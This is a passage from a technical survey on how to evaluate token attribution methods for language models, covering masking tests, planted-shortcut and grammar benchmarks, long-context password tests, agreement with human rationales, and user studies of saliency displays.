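Leave-one-out did best of the ordinary methods on SST-2. Madsen and colleagues expected this, since it uses the same masks as the test and the model has learned to handle them. Beam search looks directly for the masking order that does the most damage. Its result is a useful estimate of the best possible score, but it isn't independent evidence that beam search is faithful.

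Keeping the signs of the scores made a larger difference than the choice between leave-one-out and integrated gradients. When the ranking ignored the signs, leave-one-out fell from 51.6 to 16.6 on SST-2, because words that opposed the answer could rank as high as words that supported it. A comparison that reduces every method's scores to norms, as some of the gradient studies did, can therefore greatly understate how well a method works.

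The method relies on a mask token, so it doesn't carry over directly to most GPT-style models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* extends the idea to a model that generates text, Steerling-8B, by masking tokens throughout pretraining. It also splits faithfulness into two conditions. Agreement means that the scores predict the effect of a change to the input:

$$|\Delta \ell - \widehat{\Delta \ell}| \le \xi ,$$

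where $\Delta\ell$ is the observed change in the logit, $\widehat{\Delta\ell}$ is the change implied by the scores, and $\xi$ is the largest acceptable error. Validity means that training prepared the model for the changed input. If the input is one the model never learned to handle, accurate predictions of its effect aren't enough.

Such a model has to be trained from the start, so this method can't explain an existing chatbot. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models on standard benchmarks, although those models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. It also has an extra module for tracing outputs to human-readable concepts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masking on performance.

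Both conditions depend on which changes to the prompt we consider. In the four-word example, the leave-one-out scores exactly match the effect of removing any single word. But they predict a fall of 3 from removing C and D together, and the actual fall is 19. Masked training would make the test more valid, but it wouldn't correct the prediction for C and D.

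## How do the methods do when the right answer is known?

Deletion and insertion tests judge scores by what the model does with an altered prompt, so their results depend on how they alter it. If researchers know in advance which words the model relied on, they can leave the prompt intact and check whether those words get the highest scores. The main weakness of this test is that researchers may be wrong about which words the model relied on.

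### Planting the answer in the training data

Classifiers often learn shortcuts. For example, BERT models trained on IMDB film reviews learned to largely ignore the rest of a review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted shortcuts of their own and checked whether attribution methods found them. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) had also proposed altering datasets so that the correct attribution is known.

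Bastings and colleagues used short film-review sentences (SST-2), full reviews (IMDB) and Wikipedia comments that people had labelled as toxic or harmless. They enlarged each dataset by 20% with copies of randomly chosen examples, inserted special tokens at random positions in the copies and labelled them according to a rule. Under the simplest rule, the token #0 means label 0 and #1 means label 1. Under a harder rule, these tokens determine the label only if another special token is also in the text. Under the ordered-pair rule, #0 and #1 both appear, and whichever comes first determines the label. For the rules that need two tokens, some ordinary examples also received a single special token and kept their labels, so that one token alone did not reliably predict the label.

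Two checks support the claim that the models used the planted tokens. On new examples that all contained a shortcut, models trained with the shortcut were right at least 99.7% of the time, while models trained on the original data were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Bastings and colleagues also tried examples in which the shortcut always contradicted the original label, with very similar results. These checks give strong evidence of what decided the label. Sarpong and Commey point out that human rationales alone can't provide such evidence.

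The table gives results for IMDB. Precision is the share of top-ranked tokens that are planted, counting the top token for the one-token rule and the top two for the others. LIME fits a linear model to the outputs for many randomly masked copies of the text. The BiLSTM is a recurrent network of the kind Jain and Wallace studied.

| Method | BERT: one token | BERT: token in context | BERT: ordered pair | BiLSTM: one token | BiLSTM: token in context | BiLSTM: ordered pair |
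|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L2) | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The gradient norm was clearly the best method for BERT, but for the BiLSTM it typically found only one token of each pair. When the right answer was a single token, all four methods found it for the BiLSTM, so that test alone would have given no reason to prefer any of them.

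Settings that papers often mention only briefly changed the results just as much. With BERT on SST-2, averaging the entries of the gradient instead of taking their L2 norm lowered precision on the one-token rule from 0.99 to 0.41. On IMDB, integrated gradients scored 0.99 with a mask as the reference and 0.28 with padding. On the toxicity data, changing the target of integrated gradients from the logit to the probability lowered precision from 0.69 to about 0.28. Raising the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference.

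Integrated gradients from a zero reference gave the same results on BERT as gradient times input. Both measure the effect of shrinking a token's vector, and the normalization before BERT's first layer may largely cancel that effect.

These results come from one training run per model, and the models are now mainly of historical interest. The planted tokens are unusually clear cues, while ordinary words contribute in several ways at once. The two checks show that a model applies the rule, but not how much it relies on each of two tokens. In an ordered pair, the first token indicates the label and the second only confirms that the pair is complete. A method that ranks the first far above the second may be right but still lose half its precision.

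### Taking the answer from grammar

Planting a shortcut requires training a model, but grammar can provide a known right answer for a model that already exists. In "The dogs near the gate bark", the form of the verb depends on "dogs", not "gate". Arras and colleagues used this principle to build a benchmark of about 29,000 Wikipedia sentences. In each sentence, at least one noun between the subject and the verb differs from the subject in number, as "gate" does. A parser identified the subject, which counts as the right answer. The target score is the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, and the benchmark includes only sentences for which the model gave the correct form the higher logit.

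The measure is the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the subject's rank over the sentences. A sentence counts as 1 if the subject gets the highest score and ½ if it gets the second highest. ALTI-Logit splits the logit into the contributions of the attention blocks and traces these back to the tokens with ALTI, but it doesn't divide the MLPs' contributions. CP-LRP gives all the credit in attention to the values, while AttnLRP gives half to the attention weights.

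| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| CP-LRP | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Gradient norm | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Gradient times input | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Random scores | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

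ALTI-Logit beats AttnLRP on both GPT-2 models but loses by about as much on both Llama models. Gradient times input is at chance on GPT-2 small and not far above it on the Llama models, but scores twice the chance level on BERT. Even a high rank doesn't mean that most of the credit goes to the subject. On Llama 3.2 1B, AttnLRP put 39% of its positive credit on the subject.

Arras and colleagues couldn't explain the reversal. The marker that opens a text, a typical attention sink, may have contributed. In their sample heatmaps for Llama 3.2 1B, ALTI-Logit gave a lot of credit to the marker as well as the subject. If the marker ranks first and the subject second, the sentence scores ½ instead of 1. The shortest inputs had two tokens for GPT-2 and three for Llama, which suggests that only the Llama inputs included a marker. But this wouldn't explain why AttnLRP does worse on GPT-2.

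Wrong labels can distort the scores on a benchmark of this kind. An earlier version, which Ferrando and colleagues published in 2023, labeled the first subject in the sentence as the right answer, even if it belonged to another verb. In "When the guests leave, the dog near the gates barks", the label would be "guests" instead of "dog". ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on GPT-2 small with those labels and 0.81 with the corrected ones. This difference is as large as the gap between the best and worst decomposition methods in the new table.

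Even when the labels are correct, the model may not need the subject. In "Several students in the class were late and are", both "several" and "were" also show that the verb should be plural. Serrano (2024), in *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work*, counts such words as evidence, but Arras and colleagues count only the subject. BERT can also use the words after the verb, which may contain further clues.

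Nouns other than the subject can also affect how predictable a verb is to transformer models. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) found an effect of about 0.9 bits in ungrammatical sentences with a relative clause. If "gate" pulls the model towards "barks", a faithful method should give it negative credit. A gradient norm has no sign, so it may correctly rank "gate" highly and still get a lower score on the test as a result.

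Changing the sentence's subject is a more direct check. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) does this and then restores the original outputs of individual attention heads to see which ones bring back the model's original preference. A benchmark could use the first step as a filter, keeping a sentence only if replacing "dogs" with "dog" changes the verb form the model prefers.

Serrano also tested whether a result on grammar carries over to other kinds of evidence. She compared the L1 gradient norm and gradient times input on three models of about 7 billion parameters, using three sets of text. The first came from BLiMP, a grammar benchmark with rather artificial sentences, and the second contained more natural sentences that the models had written. In the third, the model names the protagonist of a book, and the right evidence is the book's title. The table shows what fraction of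 the ranking one has to read to reach the first piece of evidence. Lower is better, and the figures in brackets are for random rankings.

| Gradient norm on | Llama 2 | Mistral | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grammar sentences | 0.35 (0.53) | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.50 (0.54) |
| Natural grammar sentences | 0.34 (0.44) | 0.21 (0.45) | 0.52 (0.41) |
| Book titles | 0.34 (0.21) | 0.26 (0.15) | 0.38 (0.24) |

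Using more natural sentences hardly changed which method one would choose, but changing the kind of evidence did. For Llama 2 and Mistral, the gradient norm was better than chance on grammar and worse than chance on book titles. Serrano concludes that a test should use the same kind of evidence as the intended application. But the target score also changed, because the grammar tests compared two verb forms while the book test explained the name alone. In "The main character of The Wonderful Wizard of Oz is Dorothy", the words "main character" make a name likely, so they may deserve some credit, though the book test counts crediting them as an error.

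### Hiding the answer in a long text

Both kinds of test mostly use short texts, whereas many current prompts run to thousands of tokens. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted a common test of long-context models, where the model must find one fact in a large amount of unrelated text. Their prompt starts with a general instruction and ends with the question "What is the password to get into the zone of Hagazin?" Somewhere in the filler text between them, a sentence states that the password is "Yin". They used only prompts that the model answered correctly. Since the place is invented, the model is very unlikely to have learned the password in training. The random six-digit number used in *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) has the same effect.

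Zhang and colleagues count credit as correct if it goes to the instruction, the hidden message or the question, and as misplaced if it goes to the filler. TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values by sampling, and AT2 weights attention heads by what it has learned from removing parts of prompts. These are the percentages of misplaced credit for Mistral 7B.

| Method | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 5,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
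|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores for all tokens | 92.8 | 97.6 | 98.6 | 99.3 |
| Gradient norm | 89.8 | 96.8 | 97.6 | 98.8 |
| TokenSHAP | 84.5 | 89.7 | 93.6 | 96.3 |
| AT2 | 79.6 | 85.6 | 90.0 | 94.4 |

In the heatmaps examined, the misplaced credit went largely to common function words such as "the", "is" and "of", to punctuation, and to the boundaries of sentences and paragraphs. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) separates such preferences into a bias towards certain words and a bias towards certain positions. Each of the two transformers it compares scores high on one bias and low on the other.

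The paper is inconsistent about the prompt lengths it tested. It gives a range of 500 to 4,000 tokens but also calls 100 tokens the shortest length, and its tables run from 1,000 to 10,000. The 100 is probably a mistake. Giving every token an equal score puts 7.5% of the credit on the relevant tokens in a 1,000-token Llama 2 prompt, so about 75 tokens are relevant. If the prompt had only 100 tokens, even equal scores would misplace only a quarter of the credit. The paper reports that more than half was misplaced at the shortest length, which fits 500 tokens much better.

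Filler gets a larger share of the credit in longer prompts, and much of that increase comes from there being more filler. Zhang and colleagues conclude that attribution gets worse as prompts get longer, but comparing the average credit per token for relevant text and filler doesn't show a decline. With AT2 on Mistral, the average relevant token got 3.3 times as much credit as the average filler token at 1,000 tokens and about 8 times as much at 10,000. For the gradient norm, the ratio stayed at around 1.5. So AT2 distinguished relevant tokens from filler better in the longest prompts, even though nearly all its credit went to filler.

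The measure also doesn't distinguish the hidden message from the question, so a method that gave all its credit to the question would score perfectly without finding the password.

Liang and colleagues avoid both problems in their tests of DeltaTrace on Qwen3-8B. They measure how much of the inserted text is among the 10% of tokens that each method ranks highest, so a random ranking would find about 10% of it. When the model had to give two hidden values, DeltaTrace found 78% of the inserted text, FlashTrace 53% and AttnLRP 25%. When it had to give eight different keys, only DeltaTrace beat a random ranking.

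### Does the filler have no influence?

Zhang and colleagues assume that the filler has no causal influence on the answer. The filler isn't needed to answer the question, but it competes with the password for attention. If an attention head's query–key score for the password is 8 higher than for each filler token, the softmax gives the password as much attention as $e^8 \approx 2{,}981$ filler tokens combined. With 1,000 filler tokens, the password gets 2,981/3,981 of the attention, or 75%. With 10,000, it gets 23%.

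Filler can even change the answer. *SEAL* (2025) gives an example in which LongChat-7B was given a text of 20,533 tokens. A sentence hidden in the text said that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park, but the model recommended the view from Lands End. The model answered correctly after SEAL rescaled its attention.

The stress test excludes wrong answers, but filler may still have lowered the probability of a correct one. Each filler token should then get a little negative credit, which would add up to a large total over thousands of tokens. One could measure this influence by shortening the filler and seeing how much the probability of "Yin" rises. Large credit for a single "the" would still be suspicious, because removing one should hardly matter.

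### Attention Bias Optimization

Zhang and colleagues also hid three contradictory messages in one prompt, with the passwords "Yin", "Vin" and "Kin". The models tended to choose the first. When the researchers raised the query–key scores of the second message, the probability of "Vin" rose from about 14% to about 40%, and it became the answer. This led them to Attention Bias Optimization (ABO), which looks for the tokens that need more attention to make the answer likely:

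1. Give every prompt token $j$ an adjustable number $\alpha_j$, its bias, with a random starting value.
2. Add $\alpha_j$ to every query–key score for token $j$, in all heads and layers. The rest of the model stays the same.
3. Run the model and compute the loss
$$-\log p(\text{answer}) + \lambda \sum_j \sigma(\alpha_j), \qquad \sigma(\alpha) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha}} .$$
The first term falls as the answer becomes more probable. The second penalizes large biases, and $\lambda$, between 0.1 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty.
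4. Adjust the biases to lower the loss, and repeat for up to 50 to 200 steps, depending on the length of the prompt.
5. Use the final biases as the scores, rescaled to add up to one.

The head puts 0.6 of its weight on "dog", 0.3 on "stop" and 0.1 on the other tokens. A bias of 1 on "stop" multiplies the 0.3 by $e$, and the softmax then rescales the weights to sum to 1, which makes them about 0.40, 0.54 and 0.07.

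The loss has a weakness that the paper doesn't discuss. Lowering every bias by the same amount reduces the penalty but leaves the attention weights unchanged, because the softmax depends only on differences between its inputs. The loss can therefore always go a little lower, and the scores depend partly on when the optimization stops. Zhang and colleagues do acknowledge that results vary between runs.

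ABO reduced the misplaced share on Mistral to 54.7% at 1,000 tokens and 84.6% at 10,000. It beat the best other method by 7 to 25 percentage points across all models, all lengths and both versions of the test (one with a single answer token and one with several). The abstract gives the gain as 10 to 30%.

Part of this gain may come from ABO's penalty, which is meant to concentrate credit on a few tokens, because concentrated scores do better on this measure. At 1,000 tokens, AT2 gave relevant tokens 3.3 times as much credit as filler tokens on average. If that ratio held exactly for every relevant and filler token, squaring AT2's scores would raise the share of credit placed correctly from 20% to 46%, about the same as ABO's, without changing the ranking.

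A pruning test gives better evidence, since it depends only on the ranking. The researchers removed the lowest-scoring tokens from texts and asked questions that required combining facts from several passages. With half the tokens removed, Qwen3-14B answered 81.7% of the questions correctly when the pruning followed ABO's scores and 81.2% when it followed AT2's. With 95% removed, it answered 51.2% and 36.2% correctly. ABO also led by 10 to 15 points at that level on the two other models, so it does seem better at finding the few tokens that matter most.

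In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues took 50 mathematics problems that a model had answered incorrectly after misreading a word, such as "remaining" in "25% of the remaining". Raising the model's attention to the misread word corrected 45 of the answers. But the researchers had picked the words by hand, so the experiment shows that attention biases can correct a misreading, not that ABO's scores can identify the misread word.

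## Do people and models pick out the same words?

Planted tokens and invented passwords show which words an attribution should mark, but only in prompts that researchers have built for the test. For ordinary text, many studies compare the attribution with human rationales, which are the words that annotators marked as the reason for an answer. The more of these words the attribution also marks, the better it scores.

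### Counting shared words

To compare the two, a study first turns the attribution's scores into a set of marked words, for example the top 20%. If $A$ is that set and $H$ is the set that people marked, a common measure is intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap H|}{|A \cup H|}.$$

Suppose annotators mark "gorgeous", "witty" and "seductive" in "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", and the attribution marks only "gorgeous" and "seductive". The two sets have two words in common and three in total, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 0.67. The F1 score is $2|A \cap H|/(|A|+|H|)$, where $A$ is the attribution's set and $H$ is the annotators' set, and here it is 0.8. If the attribution marks "a" and "movie" instead, both scores are 0.

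The cut-off limits the IoU, which can't exceed ½ if the attribution marks four words and the annotators only two. Some studies also count matches of whole phrases, so "seductive movie" doesn't count as a match where people marked only "seductive". *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) used both kinds of count for three models that assign diagnosis codes to hospital records, marking the tokens with the highest attention weights. Whole-phrase matches stayed close to zero at every cut-off. Marking more tokens produced more matches but a lower F1, because the number of wrong tokens grew faster than the number of matches.

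A result like this has several possible causes. The models may have relied on different words than the annotators did, or the attention weights may misrepresent what the models used. The annotators may also disagree among themselves. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) notes that token-level explanations vary among both human and machine raters.

### Why a faithful attribution can look wrong

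Annotators mark the words they think justify the answer, without knowing how the model works. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) therefore describes agreement with human highlights as a stand-in for plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, give an example in which plausibility and faithfulness conflict. A film review reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." An imaginary model classifies it as negative because it associates "Iran" with negative reviews, and changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" makes the prediction positive. A faithful attribution should give most of the credit to "Iran". If annotators mark "disappointed", that attribution has an IoU of 0. An attribution that marks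 "disappointed" has an IoU of 1 but hides the fault that a developer would want to find.

In their earlier paper, Jacovi and Goldberg reject human-marked words as a test of faithfulness. They argue that an explanation should work for a model's mistakes as well as its successes, and when the model is wrong, the words people mark show what it should have used. They also cite work by Kaur and colleagues in which even experts trusted explanations too readily. *State over Tokens* (2025) cites a similar difficulty with the reasoning a model writes before its answer, where readers failed to identify which parts had influenced which.

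### Overlap and faithfulness on e-SNLI

Basu and Chakraborty checked whether attributions that agree with people also do better on a faithfulness test. They used e-SNLI, whose annotators marked the words that explain how one sentence relates to another. For each example, they compared the IoU with the win rate, the share of random word sets that the attribution beats.

| Model | Scores from | Correlation | Examples |
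|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Attention | 0.016 | 462 |
| GPT-2 | Gradients | −0.018 | 493 |
| DeepSeek 7B | Attention | 0.033 | 370 |
| DeepSeek 7B | Gradients | 0.019 | 487 |
| Mistral 7B | Attention | 0.016 | 351 |
| Mistral 7B | Gradients | 0.012 | 485 |

None of these correlations differs significantly from zero. At these sample sizes, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.1, so a true correlation above roughly 0.14 is unlikely in any row. On this task, knowing that an attribution matched the human rationale would therefore hardly help predict its win rate.

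One task cannot establish Basu and Chakraborty's conclusion that faithfulness and plausibility are independent. Across three wordings of the prompt, GPT-2 labelled only 31 to 34% of the e-SNLI examples correctly, and guessing among the three labels would get about 33%. Human rationales explain the correct label, so there is little reason for them to match the words behind what were essentially guesses. The win rate is also noisy because it depends on the removal operator and the wording of the prompt, and noise pulls a correlation towards zero.

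The comparison is also between examples, with the method held fixed, so it can't show whether methods that agree more with people are also more faithful. Evidence on this is mixed. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* cites Fayyaz and colleagues, who found that attributions were more faithful than explanations that models wrote on request, and also closer to human rationales. Sun compared highlights of single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of phrases. Pairs of phrases did best on most measures, but there was a trade-off between comprehensiveness and agreement with people.

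### When agreement is a useful check

Human rationales are a much better test of an attribution when there is separate evidence that the model used the marked words. In the hidden-password test, for example, anyone would mark the sentence containing the password, and a model that answers correctly must have used that sentence. An attribution that gives it no credit has therefore missed something the answer depended on.

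For less artificial prompts, a correct answer doesn't show that the model relied on the words people marked, because a model can be right for a bad reason. It also helps to change the marked words and see whether the answer changes. In the review about Iran, replacing "disappointed" with "delighted" might leave the prediction negative, which would be a good reason not to judge attributions for that review against the human rationale. Even if the answer does change, an attribution may be right to favour a clue that the annotators left unmarked, such as "several" in the grammar sentences.

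Comparing an attribution with the words people pick out can expose a bad attribution method, but only on examples where the model behaves as people expect. It doesn't help with the unexpected behaviour that people often want an attribution to reveal.

### What a highlight seems to claim

Jacovi and Goldberg argue in a later paper that even a faithful highlight can mislead. Readers assume that a person who highlights text has a purpose, and they assume the same of a model. They may take the highlight for a summary, chosen before the decision and containing everything that informed it, or for evidence, chosen afterwards to support a decision based on the whole text.

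The paper examines models that combine a selector, which picks out some words, with a predictor, which sees only those words. Researchers had called such highlights faithful because the predictor sees nothing else, but the selector reads the whole text and may already have determined the answer. If it learned to imitate human rationales, it could choose an answer based on "Iran" and then pass on "disappointed" because that word will lead the predictor to the same answer. The highlight would then neither summarize what mattered in the text nor show the real evidence for the answer.

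The pattern of the marks could even reveal the answer without the words, for instance if the selector marked the beginning of positive reviews and the end of negative ones. To test this, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a classifier on only the positions of the marks. The classifier predicted the decisions of three existing models of this kind better than chance wherever training worked. On AG News, which has four topics, its accuracy was 35 to 42%, compared with 25% for guessing. They point out that nothing in the design stops the predictors from using the pattern, though this result doesn't prove that they did.

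Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order, so that the model first decides from the full text and the selector then looks for words that lead the model to the same decision on their own. Readers can safely take such a highlight as evidence, because it supports the decision, comes after it and is sufficient for it. The highlight may still be incomplete. If "disappointed" alone produces a negative prediction, the selector can leave out "Iran". They don't claim that highlights are complete, but a reader who takes one for a summary will assume it is.

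Readers can misread token scores in the same way. In the "barking" example, a reader who expects a reason will look for one in the score for "from", which was never meant to provide one.

### How people read the colours

Even a reader who knows exactly what the scores mean has to read them off the display. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested how well people do this. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences each from English reviews, with every word on a red background of varying strength. The crowdworkers rated, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to a model that classifies sentiment.

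The colours were random, so they were unrelated to a word's length, meaning or place in the sentence. If people read only the colour, none of those features should affect their ratings. Schuff and colleagues analysed nearly all of the 7,500 ratings with a statistical model that estimates a separate curve for each feature and allows for the habits of individual raters.

Colour strength had by far the largest effect. For the same colour, ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. The rise may reflect the larger coloured area behind longer words. Words in longer sentences got lower ratings, and words with a strongly positive or negative meaning got higher ones. Ratings also rose gradually over the 150 sentences. Some participants said they had mixed in their own opinion. One gave a red full stop only a 3 because it was unclear why a full stop would matter.

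The same team then repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers, who gave 3,750 ratings for a fact-checking task. In a further study, 60 participants gave 9,000 ratings of review sentences coloured by integrated gradients instead of random numbers. For *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023), Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues used 150 Wikipedia sentences and another fact-checking task. They analysed ratings from 64 participants who saw random scores and 36 who saw SHAP values, which are estimates of Shapley values. The table shows which features had a significant effect.

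| Feature | English reviews, random scores | German, random scores | English reviews, integrated gradients | Wikipedia, random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How far into the experiment | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rank of the colour within the sentence | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Capital letters | No | Yes | No | Yes |
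| Grammatical role | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Position in the sentence | No | Yes | No | No |
| Word frequency | No | No | Yes | No |
| Positive or negative meaning | Yes | – | No | – |

Word length is the only feature that mattered every time. It also mattered with SHAP values, as did capital letters, grammatical role and progress through the experiment. Position within the sentence affected only the German ratings. The integrated gradients column is based on only 3,000 ratings, because the participants saw two other displays for the rest, so a "No" there is fairly weak evidence.

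The test statistics give some idea of the relative sizes of the effects, although they measure how clearly an effect stands out more than how large it is. In the original study, the statistic was 729 for colour, 4.4 for the colour's rank and 4.2 for word length. On Wikipedia, it was 581 for colour, 22 for progress through the experiment and 16 for word length. So people mostly read the colour, and the distortions are likely to matter most when two words have similar scores.

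The German study reports the effects of capital letters and grammatical role on its statistical model's underlying rating scale, not on the scale from 1 to 7. A capitalized first letter raised the rating by 0.41 (standard error 0.12). Writing the whole word in capitals raised it by 1.91, but with a standard error of 0.96, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large. Time expressions such as "today" scored 1.70 higher than punctuation marks (standard error 0.55).

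### Bars and corrected colours

The study that used integrated gradients also tested two ways to reduce these distortions. Each participant saw 50 sentences with ordinary colours, 50 with a bar chart and 50 with corrected colours.

The bars were equally wide and separate from the text, so a long word no longer had a larger coloured area. This almost eliminated the effect of word length. Schuff and colleagues had also expected the bars to stop people from judging words relative to the rest of the sentence, because a bar has a visible top and bottom, but people still did so.

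To correct the colours, software used the original study's statistical model to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, weakened or strengthened the colours of those words accordingly, and repeated this in small steps. In three published examples, this removed 84 to 100% of the predicted bias. It worked less well with real participants. Their ratings stopped drifting upwards over time, but a different effect of word length, just as strong, replaced the old one. Most of the other effects remained under both displays.

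Changing the display also shifted the ratings overall. On the underlying scale, they were 0.60 lower with bars and 1.11 higher with corrected colours than with ordinary colours, so we can't directly compare importance ratings from studies that used different displays.

### Colour that spreads to the next word

Jacovi and colleagues also wanted to know whether the colour of "New" changes how important "York" seems. They treated two neighbouring words as a phrase if the words formed a grammatical unit and occurred together unusually often.

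When the scores were random, a moderately coloured word seemed more important if the word to its left was more strongly coloured and belonged to the same phrase, as "New" does in "New York". It seemed less important if an unrelated neighbour was more strongly coloured. Neighbours on the right had no significant effect within a phrase.

These results are less secure than the one for word length. The effect of unrelated left neighbours was clear (p = 0.002), but the other two were close to the usual threshold of 0.05, at 0.038 and 0.049. With SHAP values, the pattern changed, and the effects within phrases came from the word on the right. Jacovi and colleagues suggest this may be because SHAP values of neighbouring words depend on each other. They describe the study as proof that such effects exist for English text and crowdworkers. It doesn't support a precise rule for correcting the colours,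 but it does give a reason to score "New York" as one unit.

### Do highlights help people judge a model?

Misjudging a colour slightly may do no harm if the highlights still help people with a real task. People tend to like highlights, though neither of the following results shows that they understood the model any better. In *From Prompting to Partnering* (2025), most participants said one of their favourite features was a display that linked parts of their input to parts of the output, and one said that it saved rereading the whole response. *CafGa* (2025) presents a tool that lets people group the words of a text before an attribution method scores the groups. Ten participants made explanations with it, and in 64% of later comparisons, participants rated the human-made explanations the most helpful.

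Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, measured people's performance instead. They had language models mark key facts in a question and the matching places in the answers they wrote. They asked 63 students to judge whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct. Half the answers in the pool were wrong. Each student saw ten answers, either all with highlights or all without, and had at most two minutes for each.

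| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Correct answers that students accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers that students rejected | 54.8% | 72.2% |

The highlights made students quicker and more trusting. Students accepted 45% of the wrong answers with highlights, compared with 28% without. If the published spreads are standard deviations between students, the harm is better established than the benefit, because the loss on wrong answers is about two and a half times its standard error, while the gain on correct answers is smaller than its standard error.

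Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would still improve accuracy on real datasets, where models are right more often than half the time. Their own figures show how often that has to be. If a share $p$ of the answers is correct, highlights help overall only when

$$5.7\,p > 17.4\,(1-p),$$

which means that more than about 75% of the answers must be correct. Even then, the extra accuracy would come from accepting more good answers, at the price of missing more bad ones. That is a poor bargain for anyone who is checking for errors.

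The models wrote these highlights themselves, so the highlights aren't attribution scores and may not reflect which words the models used. But more faithful highlights might not solve the problem. If a model uses the right number from a question but calculates badly, a perfectly faithful attribution would still highlight that number.

Another way to measure an explanation's usefulness is by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested this with GPT-5-mini in place of human participants. GPT-5-mini was given a passage, a question and a smaller model's answer, and had to predict that model's answer to a different question about the same passage. It made these predictions with and without an explanation of the original answer, for 1,204 pairs of questions and three such models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

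| What the explanation contained | Gain in exactly correct predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Highest-scoring token | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Highest-scoring sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Highest-scoring sentence and its top tokens | 8.1 to 8.9 |

Naming the top token was almost useless, and naming the top sentence with added tokens helped less than naming the sentence alone. Hong and Roth suggest that isolated words lack the context needed to predict an answer. They leave open how closely such predictions match people's.

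The task puts single words at a disadvantage because the follow-up question usually concerns a different fact, so a name that decided one answer may be irrelevant to the next. A task closer to what token scores measure would keep the question the same, change one word of the passage and ask people whether the model's answer will change.

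## What is lost when scores are simplified for readers?

A prompt of a thousand tokens has a thousand scores, which is more than most people want to read. Software therefore merges the scores, leaves some out, or turns them into colours or sentences. Any of these steps can change which word looks most important.

### From fragments to words

Suppose a tokenizer splits a word into three fragments with scores of −0.6, +0.1 and +0.9, and the next word is a single token with a score of +0.5. The way the software merges the fragments' scores determines which word appears to matter more.

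| Rule | Word in three fragments | Single-token word |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0.13 | 0.5 |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Sum of the positive scores only | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Summing the token scores within each word preserves conservation. If the token scores add up to a logit of 7, the word scores do too. Averaging them breaks conservation and makes a word's score depend on how the tokenizer splits it. A word with a total credit of 0.9 scores 0.9 if it is one token but 0.3 if it is three. Taking the maximum shows the strongest fragment but hides any fragment that opposed the output.

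The sum of a word's fragment scores may differ from the effect of removing the whole word. A leave-one-out score for one fragment is measured with the others still in the prompt, as when a test removes "age" from "Passage" and leaves "Pass". Measuring the word's effect requires removing all its fragments together.

### From words to sentences

The choice between sum and mean matters more for sentences, which vary more in length. A sentence of 5 tokens with a total credit of 2 has a mean of 0.4, while one of 40 tokens with a total of 4 has a mean of 0.1. Every neutral word around the important ones lowers the long sentence's mean. The mean can still help someone shorten a prompt, since it gives the credit per token. The sum can instead favor long sentences too much, because many tiny scores on filler can add up to a large total.

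Opposing scores also cancel when they are summed. A sentence with one word at +3 and another at −3 gets 0, the same as a sentence that had no effect on the output. Also showing the sum of the absolute values, which is 6 for the first sentence, would distinguish the two.

The argument for using sentences is that isolated words give readers too little information. In Hong and Roth's experiment, GPT-5-mini predicted another model's answers. Naming the top three sentences instead of one raised the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 percentage points, while naming three tokens instead of one barely helped.

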